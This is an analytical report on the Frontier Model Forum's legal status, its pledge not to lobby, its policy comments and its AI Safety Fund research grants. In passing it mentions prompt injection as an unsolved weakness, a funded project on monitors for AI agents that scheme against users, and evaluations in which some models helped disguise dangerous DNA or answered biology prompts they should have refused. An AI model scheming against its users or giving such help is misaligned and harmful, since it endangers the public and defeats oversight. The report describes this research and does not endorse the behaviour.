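The rules have two main exceptions. Leagues do not have to give notice if substantially all of their members' dues are non-deductible anyway, but this is unlikely to help a body whose members are large companies. The rules also do not apply to in-house lobbying costs of $2,000 or less a year.

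The $2,000 limit is very small. An executive on $400,000 a year earns about $192 an hour, so $2,000 would pay for roughly ten hours of the executive's time. Overheads such as rent don't count towards the limit, but the exception covers only in-house costs, which exclude payments to an outside lobbying firm. A league may stay within the exception if it writes a few letters to Congress, but almost certainly won't if it runs a serious campaign.

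### What Form 990 must disclose

Outsiders can check some of this on Form 990. A league that goes over the $2,000 threshold must report its total spending on lobbying and other political activity, and the dues that paid for it. Leagues that receive dues report this in Part III of Schedule C, a supplement to the form, according to IRS instructions. A league that owes proxy tax reports it separately on Form 990-T, according to the IRS's *Proxy tax* page.

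Charities that use the spending test must give more detail. They report their total and grassroots lobbying spending, each alongside its limit, so readers can see how close they are to each limit.

Section 6033(e) requires a league to disclose only totals. The league does not have to name the bills it lobbied on, the officials it spoke to or the positions it took. It could report $50,000 of lobbying without revealing whether it supported or opposed a safety law.

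A tax return that reports no lobbying is better evidence than a statement on a website, because an officer signs the return under penalty of perjury and the tax code defines what counts as lobbying. But that definition leaves out much contact with officials, so a league could truthfully report no lobbying and still have had some influence on policy.

The information also arrives late, because a league with an extension can file more than ten months after its financial year ends. By then, the legislature may have finished considering the bill in question. Under the current U.S. Code, an organisation that fails to file loses its exemption automatically only after the third consecutive year, and the IRS must warn it after the second.

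### Why companies may still prefer a league

A charity, such as METR, could do much of what the Forum does, including publishing guidance, holding workshops and paying for research. The Forum's founders do not seem to have explained publicly why they chose a business league instead.

Tax savings are unlikely to be the main reason. Companies can deduct dues to a business league as a business expense, while they can deduct gifts to a charity only within percentage limits. The difference could matter to a small firm, but deducting a fee of perhaps $500,000 a year would barely change Microsoft's tax bill under either rule.

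Control was probably more important. Members may openly run a league for their common interest. A charity can have company employees on its board, but it must operate for public purposes. If its donors decided which safety findings to publish, it could face questions about whose interests it served, and the founders may have wanted to avoid that.

A charity funded equally by six companies might also be classified as a private foundation, which is subject to tighter rules. To avoid that classification, a charity generally needs fairly broad financial support.

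If the member firms decided in 2027 to have the Forum lobby for a federal law on model testing, they would not have to change its tax status as a league. The firms may have no such plan, but they could change their minds, which matters to anyone relying on the promise.

Being a league makes it harder for the Forum to raise money from donors and foundations. Supporters cannot deduct what they give it as a charitable gift. Private foundations can fund a league's charitable projects, but they have to supervise how it spends the money and collect reports, which they generally need not do when they give to a public charity. Many foundations would rather find another recipient.

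This may help explain why the Meridian Institute, rather than the Forum, first held the AI Safety Fund's money, part of which was philanthropic. The Forum now manages the fund, so the difficulty could evidently be overcome. But a safety body that wanted to depend less on AI companies would find it much easier to raise money from others if it were a charity.

### What could make the promise binding

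An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's mission page has the same sentence about lobbying, except that the public benefits relate to "AI safety" instead of "AI safety and security". Both versions say that the Forum "does not" lobby, which describes its practice. Neither says that it is barred from lobbying in future, cites a bylaw or contract that would prevent it, or explains what would happen if it did.

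The promise also does not define lobbying, so outsiders cannot be sure what it rules out. Mark Fagan, the Harvard lecturer, told Fortune (2023) that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. On that view, the Forum could break its promise by sending comments to a government agency. Tax law defines lobbying much more narrowly.

The Forum could strengthen the commitment most simply by writing it into its bylaws, if it is not there already. This would bind the executive director and the operating board, but members or directors can usually amend bylaws, and a member of the public could not normally sue to enforce them. Delaware keeps a public record of corporations' founding certificates, so putting the ban in the Forum's certificate would at least let outsiders see if the Forum removed it. Requiring all six firms to agree to any change would help more,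 because any one firm could then keep the ban in place.

A contract could give an outsider the power to enforce the promise not to lobby. For example, a philanthropic donor to the AI Safety Fund could require the Forum to return the donation if the Forum started lobbying. This would work only if the donor checked what the Forum was doing and the sum was large enough for the member firms to care. The membership agreement would be a weaker place for the promise, since the six firms could agree among themselves to change the terms.

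If the Forum became a charity, the IRS would enforce limits on its lobbying, but those limits would still allow some, so the Forum would also need to keep its own stricter promise. A private foundation comes closer to a ban, because federal law taxes nearly all of its lobbying spending. The firms could also set up a charity for research and keep the league for everything else. That would do more for the independence of the research than for the promise not to lobby, because the charity's limits would not apply to the league.

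Public reporting would be the easiest improvement, and the Forum could start without changing its legal form or asking permission. It could publish its definition of lobbying and a yearly list of its meetings with legislators and officials, including the subjects discussed. It could also post its Form 990 on its website as soon as it files the form. This would not prevent the Forum from lobbying, but legislators' staff could check the list against their own diaries, and journalists could ask about any missing meetings.

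## Where does technical advice end and lobbying begin?

Under US law, almost everything the Frontier Model Forum has publicly told the government counts as advice. The lobbying disclosure law exempts written comments and congressional testimony, and tax law mostly doesn't count them as lobbying unless they concern a bill. EU rules would class most of the same work as interest representation, the EU's term for lobbying. The Forum can truthfully say that it does not lobby in the US legal sense, even though it regularly asks officials to adopt particular policies.

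### Three legal definitions

Tax law defines lobbying most narrowly, covering mainly legislation, public campaigns about it and contact with the most senior executive officials. In one example in the Treasury regulation, a company accepts an invitation to testify before Congress and supports a proposed rule on property appraisals. According to the copy of the regulation on the website CustomsMobile, this is not lobbying because the company takes no view on any specific legislation.

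By that logic, the Forum could spend all year pressing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to adopt a testing method that suited its members. It could still report no lobbying on its tax return, as long as it did not try to influence bills or the most senior officials.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which sets out who must register with Congress as a lobbyist, covers more subjects. According to the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* page, the Act's central term, "lobbying contact", means a spoken or written communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about legislation, a regulation, a federal programme or a government policy. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, and senior political appointees in the agencies.

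Most career civil servants are not covered officials, however senior they are. The Forum could phone a career scientist at NIST every day about a draft standard without making a lobbying contact. This gap probably matters more than the exceptions for public comments, because career staff write much of the technical guidance and nobody has to disclose the calls.

An organisation can also make some lobbying contacts without registering. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), an employee becomes a lobbyist only after making more than one contact and spending at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over three months. The employer must then register if its lobbying costs exceed $16,000 in a quarter.

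For someone who works 40 hours a week, 20% is eight hours. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, and each of his colleagues could spend seven hours a week on lobbying without the Forum having to register. Even if one of them reached 20%, the Forum could spend up to $64,000 a year on lobbying without registering, or about 2% of its second-year income, if it spread the spending evenly over the year.

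The Act excludes several kinds of communication from lobbying contacts:

- testimony to a congressional committee;
- written answers to a covered official's request for specific information;
- replies to a public notice that invites comments;
- written comments in a public proceeding.

Under U.S. House of Representatives guidance, a communication covered by these exceptions still counts as lobbying activity if it supports lobbying contacts. If Meserole testified and then pressed two committee aides to add a clause to a bill, the hours he had spent on the testimony could count towards the 20% threshold.

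The EU has the broadest definition. The Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2022), the office that runs the EU's public list of lobbyists, describes interest representation as any activity intended to influence how policy or legislation is made or implemented. The rules set no minimum for hours or money. They list position papers and consultation responses as examples, but exclude replies to an institution's direct and specific request for facts, data or expertise.

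Registration in the EU is voluntary in principle, but the Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2025) explains that institutions require it for certain key lobbying activities. European commissioners, for example, meet only registered lobbyists. The EU agreement governing the register lets each institution decide which activities require registration.

### What the Forum has asked for

The Frontier Model Forum lists five public comments and one congressional testimony among its publications. All six went to US bodies, so the EU's definition can only show how similar work would be classed in the EU.

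Many of the requests are for research. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI*, sent to NIST's AI Safety Institute in December 2024, calls for experts to work out how an attacker might combine general-purpose models with specialised models for chemistry and biology, and for researchers to design tests for each scenario. It also suggests studying whether frontier models know where laboratories store pathogens and how to get round controls on dangerous substances. Such studies could embarrass the Forum's member firms because they would test the firms' own products.

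The Commerce Department later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In March 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) asked CAISI for research and guidance on AI agents. The Forum acknowledged that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, is a "currently unsolved weakness" in large language models. It encouraged NIST to consider funding research on resisting it. Publicly funded research would benefit the Forum's members, who sell products with this weakness, but also their rivals and customers.

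Requests about how developers should measure and disclose risk could benefit the members more directly. In September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum (2024) commented on NIST's draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. In the draft, NIST told developers to document their safety tests in enough detail for others to reproduce them, and to share their methods and results. The Forum wanted NIST to emphasize the dangers of disclosure more, arguing that published details could help attackers or leak into the training data of future models and make the tests useless. It suggested publishing some test prompts and keeping others hidden.

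This is a reasonable compromise, and examiners do much the same when they release old exam papers and keep next year's secret. But it would also let companies keep more of their testing private, which makes it harder for outsiders to find weak tests. The Forum did not propose letting an independent body see the hidden part.

The Forum also asked NIST to say whether it endorsed a "marginal risk" approach, which measures how much risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. If a search engine gives the same dangerous instructions, a chatbot that repeats them adds little risk. The approach makes sense for a single product, but the result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. If each developer compares its new model with rivals' models already on sale, every release can appear to add little risk while the total keeps growing. The Forum accepted that absolute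 risk may be a better measure for some harms, such as bias.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) raised marginal risk again in its September 2025 comments on NIST's outline for a standard on AI testing. This time the comparison was with "other available applications and resources, including non-AI tools", which could include existing AI models. The Forum's main request was for an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI, which would draw on practices in the Forum's own technical reports.

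That request probably helped the members more than any other in the five comments. If a standard follows practices that six companies already use, they have little to change, while a rival may have to rebuild its testing. The Forum also wanted testers to involve scientists with advanced degrees and laboratory experience. This is sensible for tests involving viruses, but Google can afford a team of virologists more easily than a start-up can.

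The AI Action Plan, which the White House began preparing in early 2025, raised broader political questions. In its *FMF Response* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked the government to keep investing in the science of AI testing, lead on international standards and work with foreign testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. It also supported programmes, which it described as voluntary, in which government experts test models before and after release. Such programmes would give members access to classified expertise on weapons without obliging them to submit a model. The Forum took no position on state AI laws, copyright or export controls.

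None of the five comments proposed a binding duty on developers. Several of the agencies had asked only about research or voluntary guidance, so the omission is weak evidence of bias in any single comment. But it was consistent across 18 months of advice on risks that the Forum itself calls serious.

### The 2026 testimony

The Frontier Model Forum came closest to ordinary lobbying in June 2026, when Chris Meserole testified to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he promised to refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures" and added in a footnote that the Forum has a policy against lobbying. This goes slightly further than the Forum's mission page, where it says only that it does not lobby. The footnote links to the Forum's governance page, but the policy's text does not seem to be public.

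Meserole then recommended that policymakers improve existing channels for sharing information about AI threats "rather than creating entirely new channels". He also called for clear guidance on what companies can tell one another under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government.

His advice about existing channels could be right, since companies may be more willing to share warnings with people they already trust. But one of those channels belongs to the Forum, and others are voluntary arrangements between its members and the government. Anyone who wanted Congress to create a mandatory reporting system would reasonably have taken his advice as an argument against it.

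The members' commercial interest is clearest in Meserole's testimony on adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. He argued that the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that attackers can use it freely if someone releases it. He also said that efforts to protect critical infrastructure will be ineffective without parallel action on distillation. The safety concern is plausible, but the testimony did not mention that distillation also lets competitors copy products that the Forum's members spent billions of dollars developing.

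The table applies the three definitions to this record. It includes a workshop at NIST in May 2026 and, for comparison, a hypothetical series of private calls.

| Communication | US tax law | Lobbying Disclosure Act | EU rules, if an EU institution received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four comments to NIST and its AI unit | Not lobbying: no bill or top official involved | Not a lobbying contact: exceptions for public comments | Interest representation |
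| Response on the AI Action Plan | Probably not lobbying | Not a lobbying contact: exception for replies to a public notice | Interest representation |
| Testimony to Congress | Probably not lobbying: no view on a specific bill | Not a lobbying contact: exception for testimony | Probably interest representation, because it went beyond facts |
| Presentation at a NIST workshop | Not lobbying | Probably not a lobbying contact, depending on who attended | Depends on what NIST requested and whether the aim was to influence policy |
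| Imaginary private calls to career NIST staff about a draft standard | Not lobbying | Not a lobbying contact | Interest representation |

Under the exceptions, the Forum's Action Plan response did not count as a lobbying contact because the White House science office had requested comments. That office is part of the Executive Office of the President, so everyone who works there is a covered official, and the same text sent to them without an invitation would have counted.

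Neither the Forum's mission page nor Meserole's testimony mentions an entry in the US or EU lobbying register. A US entry would be hard to reconcile with a policy against lobbying. The absence of a US entry would prove little, because an organization can have regular contact with officials without reaching the time and spending thresholds for registration. An EU entry would be weaker evidence of lobbying than a US one, since universities and think tanks also register there.

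### Would a disinterested expert have asked for the same things?

On the day the companies announced the Forum, Fortune raised the possibility that it was a lobby. Its reporter, Confino, asked the founders for a response, but OpenAI, Google and Microsoft referred him to their press release and Anthropic did not reply.

Mark Fagan of Harvard gave Fortune a broad definition of lobbying that covers any attempt to influence policymaking. By that definition, the Forum has lobbied repeatedly, but so has nearly everyone else who answered the same requests, including academics with no financial interest in the result. The definition is a useful warning to officials but does little to help them distinguish good advice from self-serving arguments.

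The Forum's defenders can reply that it is doing what the agencies asked. When NIST (2024) requested views on chemical and biological models, it encouraged people to send best practices, case studies and "actionable recommendations". The process is also fairly open, since critics can read the Forum's comments and send their own. NIST told contributors to the testing standard that their submissions would become part of the public record.

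Governments can be slow to publish submissions, though. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that by 25 March 2025 the administration had received more than 8,000 submissions on the Action Plan and had not yet released them. The Forum did post its own. Even with so many submissions, officials have good reason to read one from a body that represents six leading developers more closely than they read most others.

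An invited reply is legitimate but not necessarily neutral. Comparing the Forum's requests with what others asked for in response to the same notices is a better test of neutrality than whether the Forum was invited to reply.

The Forum and academic biosecurity experts agreed that the government should develop better tests for chemical and biological AI models. The experts also called for ways to verify that developers' safeguards work and for tools to detect highly sensitive biological data in training sets (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI*, 2024).

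Responses to the misuse guidance differed in a similar way. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, wanted developers of the most capable models to adopt safety frameworks. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) requested a way to report misuse after a model's release. The Forum asked for neither. The Center is part of a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, so a group could suggest a way to report misuse without being hostile to the companies.

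Even so, the Forum was more restrained than an ordinary trade association. SIIA, which represents software and information companies, told NIST to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. Companies could easily treat such practices as optional. The Forum also noted that the science was immature, but concluded only that NIST should update its advice as knowledge improved.

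These comparisons suggest that self-interest affected what the Forum left out more than what it said. An independent scientist could support most of its technical points. But an official who relied only on the Forum would hear much less about checking up on developers.

### What the members do in their own names

The member firms do not need the Forum to lobby for them. In its own response on the AI Action Plan, Google asked the White House to override state AI laws and keep export controls balanced, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). The Forum's response avoided such questions. Anthropic and OpenAI also sent their own responses, as did TechNet (2025), a trade association whose members include many leading AI developers.

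The companies also employ registered lobbyists. An employer of lobbyists must report every quarter how much it spent on lobbying and which issues it lobbied on, and must report its political contributions twice a year. As of October 2026, the latest complete reports cover the period to the end of June. They are of limited use for studying AI policy because each company gives one total for all its lobbying. Amazon's total, for example, covers AI, taxes, labour law and everything else it discusses with Congress.

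Political spending shows how far the firms disagree. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has personally funded Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes much state regulation of AI.

The Forum's promise not to lobby is less of a sacrifice because its six member firms cannot agree on state AI laws. They would struggle to write a joint position, and trying to might break up their technical work. Under the promise, they can work together on jailbreaks while opposing one another in Congress. They would give up more by not lobbying on an issue where they all wanted the same law, and distillation may be such an issue.

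If the Forum lobbied, it would probably have to name any member company that contributed enough money to the lobbying. The law treats an association that lobbies as the client, but the association must still name any member that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter towards the lobbying and takes an active part in planning it. Under U.S. House of Representatives guidance, merely paying dues is a passive role, but sitting on a committee responsible for lobbying decisions is an active one. Each of the six firms has a seat on the Forum's operating board, which would probably count as an active role.

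### Can agreed language help the members lobby?

A body that never lobbies can still help its members lobby by giving them shared definitions and letting them claim expert consensus. A company's lobbyist is more persuasive when they can say that rival companies and their scientists define the problem the same way.

The Forum's briefs enter policy debates. Three of the four changes it sought to NIST's misuse guidance repeated positions from its July 2024 brief on safety evaluations. These changes concerned marginal risk, disclosure and the difference between a model and a finished product. The AI Alliance, another industry group, separately urged NIST to build on the brief's best practices, although it mainly wanted to protect openly released models.

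The debate on distillation is a more revealing case because the dates are known. On 12 February 2026, Google published a report that covered distillation, and OpenAI wrote to a House committee on competition with China. The Forum published its brief on 23 February, the same day Anthropic published its own account. In June, Meserole told Congress that distillation creates serious risks, citing those three companies' documents.

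OpenAI wrote before the Forum published its brief, so it cannot have taken its argument from the finished version. Instead, the Forum seems to have drawn on the firms' claims. Three firms made claims about a threat to their business, and the head of the Forum, which does not lobby, then repeated them to Congress as a matter of public safety. He also cited outside writers, and the firms are the most likely to notice when someone copies their models. But members of Congress could easily have mistaken the Forum for an independent source.

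Definitions can also help companies in less obvious ways. The Frontier Model Forum's slides for the NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a government authority about a qualifying incident. The distinction is clear and useful. If legislators adopted it, they might require reports only of qualifying incidents and leave the rest to voluntary exchange, which would probably suit the companies.

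Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, research counts as lobbying activity if the researcher intends it, at the time, for use in lobbying contacts. Coordination with other people's lobbying also counts. A brief the Forum wrote to help engineers would not count just because a Meta lobbyist later quoted it, but a brief written for the lobbyist would. Even then, the Forum would not have to register unless one of its own employees made more than one lobbying contact and met the time test. The Forum could therefore prepare material for its members' lobbyists full time and never appear in the register, provided it left the meetings to them.

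## What research do these bodies pay for, and how independent is it?

The Frontier Model Forum pays for outside research mainly through the AI Safety Fund, which has made 23 grants worth about $9.2 million since 2024. Many of the projects test whether AI models could help people carry out biological attacks or cyberattacks. The Forum, which its member firms control, took over the fund from a separate non-profit in 2025 and now decides who gets the remaining money.

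### Where the money came from

The Forum launched the fund on 25 October 2023 with money from its four founding companies and four philanthropic donors. According to AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024), a copy of the launch announcement, the donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. The initial commitment was over $10 million, but the Forum calls the fund a $12 million initiative in its annual report. Amazon and Meta are not on its list of supporters.

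The Forum does not appear to have published how much each supporter gave. The fund would have more reason to avoid offending the companies if they had supplied nearly all the money than if the philanthropists had supplied half.

The fund's first administrator was the Meridian Institute, a non-profit that organises cooperation on policy problems. Meridian was legally separate from the member companies but planned to draw on their expertise, according to its launch notice, which the grants website Granted AI copied.

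### The two rounds of grants

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Start of awards | April 2024 | November 2025 |
| How the fund found applicants | By invitation | Open calls, with over 100 proposals |
| Grants | 12 | 11 |
| Total | $4 million | Over $5.2 million |
| Average grant | About $333,000 | About $473,000 |
| Main topics | Biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities, deceptive behaviour by AI | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents, synthetic content |

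The fund approached its first recipients itself, as Meridian explained in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This was a quick way to start, but it favoured researchers the organisers already knew. Meridian promised to name the recipients on the fund's website that July and to make their results available there. The Forum's annual report describes the work of only two of the 12 recipients, SecureBio (a research non-profit in Massachusetts) and the company Nemesys Insights.

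Both received grants again in the second round. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists all 11 recipients but not how much each received.

| Recipient | Project |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by AI agents from their outward behaviour |
| California Institute of Technology | AI detection of "protein mimetic" biological threats |
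| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of AI agents |
| Faculty AI | Automated attempts to draw dangerous biological help from models |
| FAR.AI | Measurement of the "safety-adversary gap" in language models |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven design of experiments |
| Morgan State University | Comparison of people's performance in cybersecurity work with and without AI |
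| Nemesys Insights | Benchmark and human study on ICS, probably industrial control systems |
| SecureBio | Tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers |
| University of Toronto | The role of sanctions in regulating groups of AI agents |

The fund had asked for proposals on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images and audio, but none of the titles clearly concerns it. The proposals may have been weak, or a project may cover the subject under a less obvious title.

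The list includes projects that are risky for the companies. Apollo's project assumes that AI agents may secretly work against their users, and several others could produce evidence that a member's product is dangerous.

### How the fund chooses projects

The AI Safety Fund set the topics for the second round in calls for proposals, which Meridian issued in late 2024. The fund offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project for biosecurity (*RFP*, 2024) and cybersecurity, and up to $500,000 for work on agents and synthetic content. No project could last more than a year.

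It is unclear who chose the topics, but they closely matched the Forum's agenda. The calls linked to the Forum's definition of a frontier model. The biosecurity call of November 2024 was also for much the same studies of what models know about pathogen stores and controlled substances that the Forum recommended to the US government two weeks later. The same outside experts may have influenced both documents. Still, the similarity suggests that using a separate administrator did not bring in an independent view of which risks mattered.

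Evaluators then scored each proposal on eight criteria: impact, feasibility, relevance, peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity and accessibility. In the calls, Meridian did not name the evaluators or explain who made the final decision. It told applicants that the fund "is independent of its funders" and that criticism of the funders would not rule out a grant. This promise is useful, but a rejected critic would find it hard to prove the fund had broken it.

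Access to models is a tighter limit on what grantees can discover. In the first round, the fund paid only for research on deployed models, and the cybersecurity and agent calls kept that focus. The calls offered no access to unreleased models or to versions without safeguards, so under the fund's standard terms, researchers could examine a model for dangers only after its release.

The fund asked applicants to make their work openly available unless this could cause harm or compromise privacy, in which case they had to justify restricting it. They also needed a plan for handling sensitive discoveries. The calls gave the companies no right to approve results, but winners had to sign a separate grant agreement, and its terms would determine whether anyone could delay or prevent publication.

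### What changed when the Forum took over

Applications for the second round closed in January 2025, about five months before Meridian announced its closure. Meridian wrote the calls, and the Forum made the awards in November. The Forum did not say in its announcement how much of the reviewing Meridian had finished or whether the same evaluators stayed on.

Under Meridian, the AI Safety Fund had presented its distance from the companies as a strength. In its notice about the move, it instead praised the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and expected the Forum to direct research money towards new safety priorities. This has some merit, because developers know which tests they need, and a grant does more good if somebody uses the result.

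Under Meridian, a company that disliked a proposal would have had to persuade a separate organisation to reject it. The companies' representatives now oversee the executive director whose staff manage the fund. Two of the six represent Amazon and Meta, so firms not listed as supporters also have a say. The Forum does not appear to have published any rule that keeps its operating board out of grant decisions. Publishing a short rule of that kind, along with the names of outside reviewers, would restore much of the lost independence with very little effort.

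The effect will be clearest in how the Frontier Model Forum spends the rest of its AI Safety Fund. If the fund had $12 million in total, at most $2.8 million is left, before administrative costs. A late August 2026 version of the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists no third round. The Forum plans to use the money for "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". When a project is narrow, the funder usually chooses the research question as well as the researchers.

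### What the research has found

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is the fund's best-known product. Its 322 questions cover problems that arise in laboratory work with viruses, many of which people normally learn to solve through experience. The questions come with original photographs and microscope images, so a model has to interpret them as well as recall facts. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper led by SecureBio researchers, reports that models had outperformed human experts at this kind of troubleshooting. Company safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the test, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

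Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, arranged by the stages of an attack so that developers can see where a model would help an attacker most. At the time of the Forum's annual report, the prompts and related papers were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

A model can answer questions about a virus without being much help to someone with no laboratory experience. The Forum therefore also paid for a laboratory trial, outside the AI Safety Fund, together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. The Forum announced in June 2025 that novices would attempt a long biological procedure, some with AI and the others with only the internet.

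*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) very probably describes this trial, since the design, size and timing match. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructor or protocol, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones.

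| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close (P = 0.059). The AI group had higher completion at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. In a pooled analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a hindrance or a large advantage.

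The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into capable virologists within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence that they made no difference, because only nine people finished the core tasks. It also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

### Has any result been unwelcome to a member firm?

The member companies had little reason to suppress the virology test. It gave regulators a reason to worry about the companies' products, but developers need such tests to decide when a model requires stronger safeguards, and a high score is also a sign of a capable model.

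The laboratory trial was more favorable to the companies, since its main result suggests that the danger was smaller than the benchmarks implied. A less flattering result was that participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants could switch freely between the three companies' models, so the trial was not designed to show whether one firm's product was more dangerous than another's.

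A finding against a named member would be a better test of independence. The fund's recipients have produced such findings, but apparently not with its money. In ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues asked AI agents to disguise dangerous DNA sequences so that DNA synthesis companies would not recognise them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused every time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview largely complied and scored 0.78 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts.

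This result is awkward for Google. Liu and colleagues thank Sentinel Bio, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and unnamed "additional collaborator organizations" for funding, but do not name the AI Safety Fund. AI companies were already using the tasks by mid-2025, before SecureBio won its second grant.

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), written by Amazon's own researchers, includes unfavourable findings about the model from Nemesys, an outside evaluator. Nemesys gave the model 120 biology prompts. The model answered 78 directly, including 44 that experts had marked as ones it should definitely refuse, a failure rate of 61%. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability that was necessary, but not sufficient, to cross Amazon's threshold for biological danger.

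Nothing links that work to the AI Safety Fund either. The work does show that a grantee was willing to criticise a member's model and that the member was willing to publish the criticism. But the fund's recipients may also depend on the same companies in other ways. If Amazon paid for the assessment, as developers often do, Nemesys had both a grant and a commercial relationship to protect by staying on good terms with the Forum's members.

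### How the fund compares with other sources of money

The AI Safety Fund is fairly small. It has awarded an average of about $3 million a year since its launch, while the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on new technologies, gives about $5 million a year in AI safety grants. The British government's AI Security Institute runs a larger programme, the Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The institute put the money available at £27 million, or about $35 million at $1.30 to the pound. The first round had more than 800 applications and 60 grantees.

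OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, more than the AI Safety Fund's whole second round. So a company can fund outside research through a body it does not help govern. OpenAI may still have some influence as a large donor, but the government institute has other funding and does not answer to a board of AI companies.

The Forum can offer researchers cooperation from several developers at once. The models in the laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The companies presumably had to arrange this, and an unconnected charity might have struggled to persuade all three. The fund's focus on biological and cyber risks also usefully complements broader programmes. Its projects tend to produce tests that a developer can run again on the next model, even if the results for the current one soon go out of date.

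It is harder to judge whether the fund has spent its money well. The second-round projects could run for a year from late 2025, so some may not have finished. That does not explain why ten first-round recipients are missing from the Forum's annual report. At the average grant size, those ten received about $3.3 million in total. Their projects may have failed, produced results too dangerous to release, or led to papers that readers have not connected with the fund. The Forum could clear up much of this by publishing a list of every grant with its amount and outcome, and a short explanation where the results have to stay private.

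## How does the Forum's technical work become a standard or a legal duty?

The Frontier Model Forum's publications do not bind its members or anyone else. Its guidance can gain legal force only if a standards body or a legislature adopts it, and there is little proof that either has done so. However, California now requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a type of document that Forum members were among the first to write. The law leaves most of the framework's contents to the developers.

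### From company practice to law

The Forum's work on biological risks shows how an idea could travel from a company's safety team to a statute:

1. A member firm devises its own tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.
2. Its specialists compare methods with other firms and outside experts, as in the meetings of the Frontier Model Forum's AI-Bio workstream.
3. The Forum publishes an issue brief, a short paper on a single question. The meetings helped to inform three briefs, including the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025).
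4. The Forum publishes a longer technical report on how companies put the ideas into practice.
5. It sends comments to a standards agency, usually NIST.
6. A standards body turns the guidance into a formal standard.
7. A legislature or regulator refers to the standard in law.

No Frontier Model Forum document appears to have become a standard or a legal duty. The biology work has not yet led to a technical report of its own, and much of it is provisional. Four of the 12 issue briefs on the Forum's October 2025 publications list have "preliminary" in their titles, and three of those four are on biology. For the general reports, the furthest step so far is a comment to NIST in which the Forum asked for an appendix based partly on them.

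A practice can also become a legal duty without most of these steps. Legislators can read the companies' own safety documents and write a law about them without waiting for a standard.

### How a Forum report differs from a consensus standard

A consensus standard comes from a body with an open procedure, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The US government's Circular A-119 lists what federal agencies should look for in such a body: openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by general agreement. The Forum produces its reports much more privately.

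| | Consensus standard | Forum report |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Any interested party | Member firms and the experts they consult |
| Balance | No single interest should dominate | No published rule limits the companies' influence |
| Objections | The committee must consider them | Readers can send comments after publication |
| Appeals | Formal procedure | No published procedure |
| Typical wording | Requirements that someone can check | Descriptions of current practice, with options |

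A standards committee has to deal with objections before it adopts a text. A start-up could object that a recommended test is too expensive, or a campaign group could object that a report lets companies keep too many results private. At the Forum, they could email their objections instead. In *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*, the Forum promises "careful review" before publication but does not name the reviewers.

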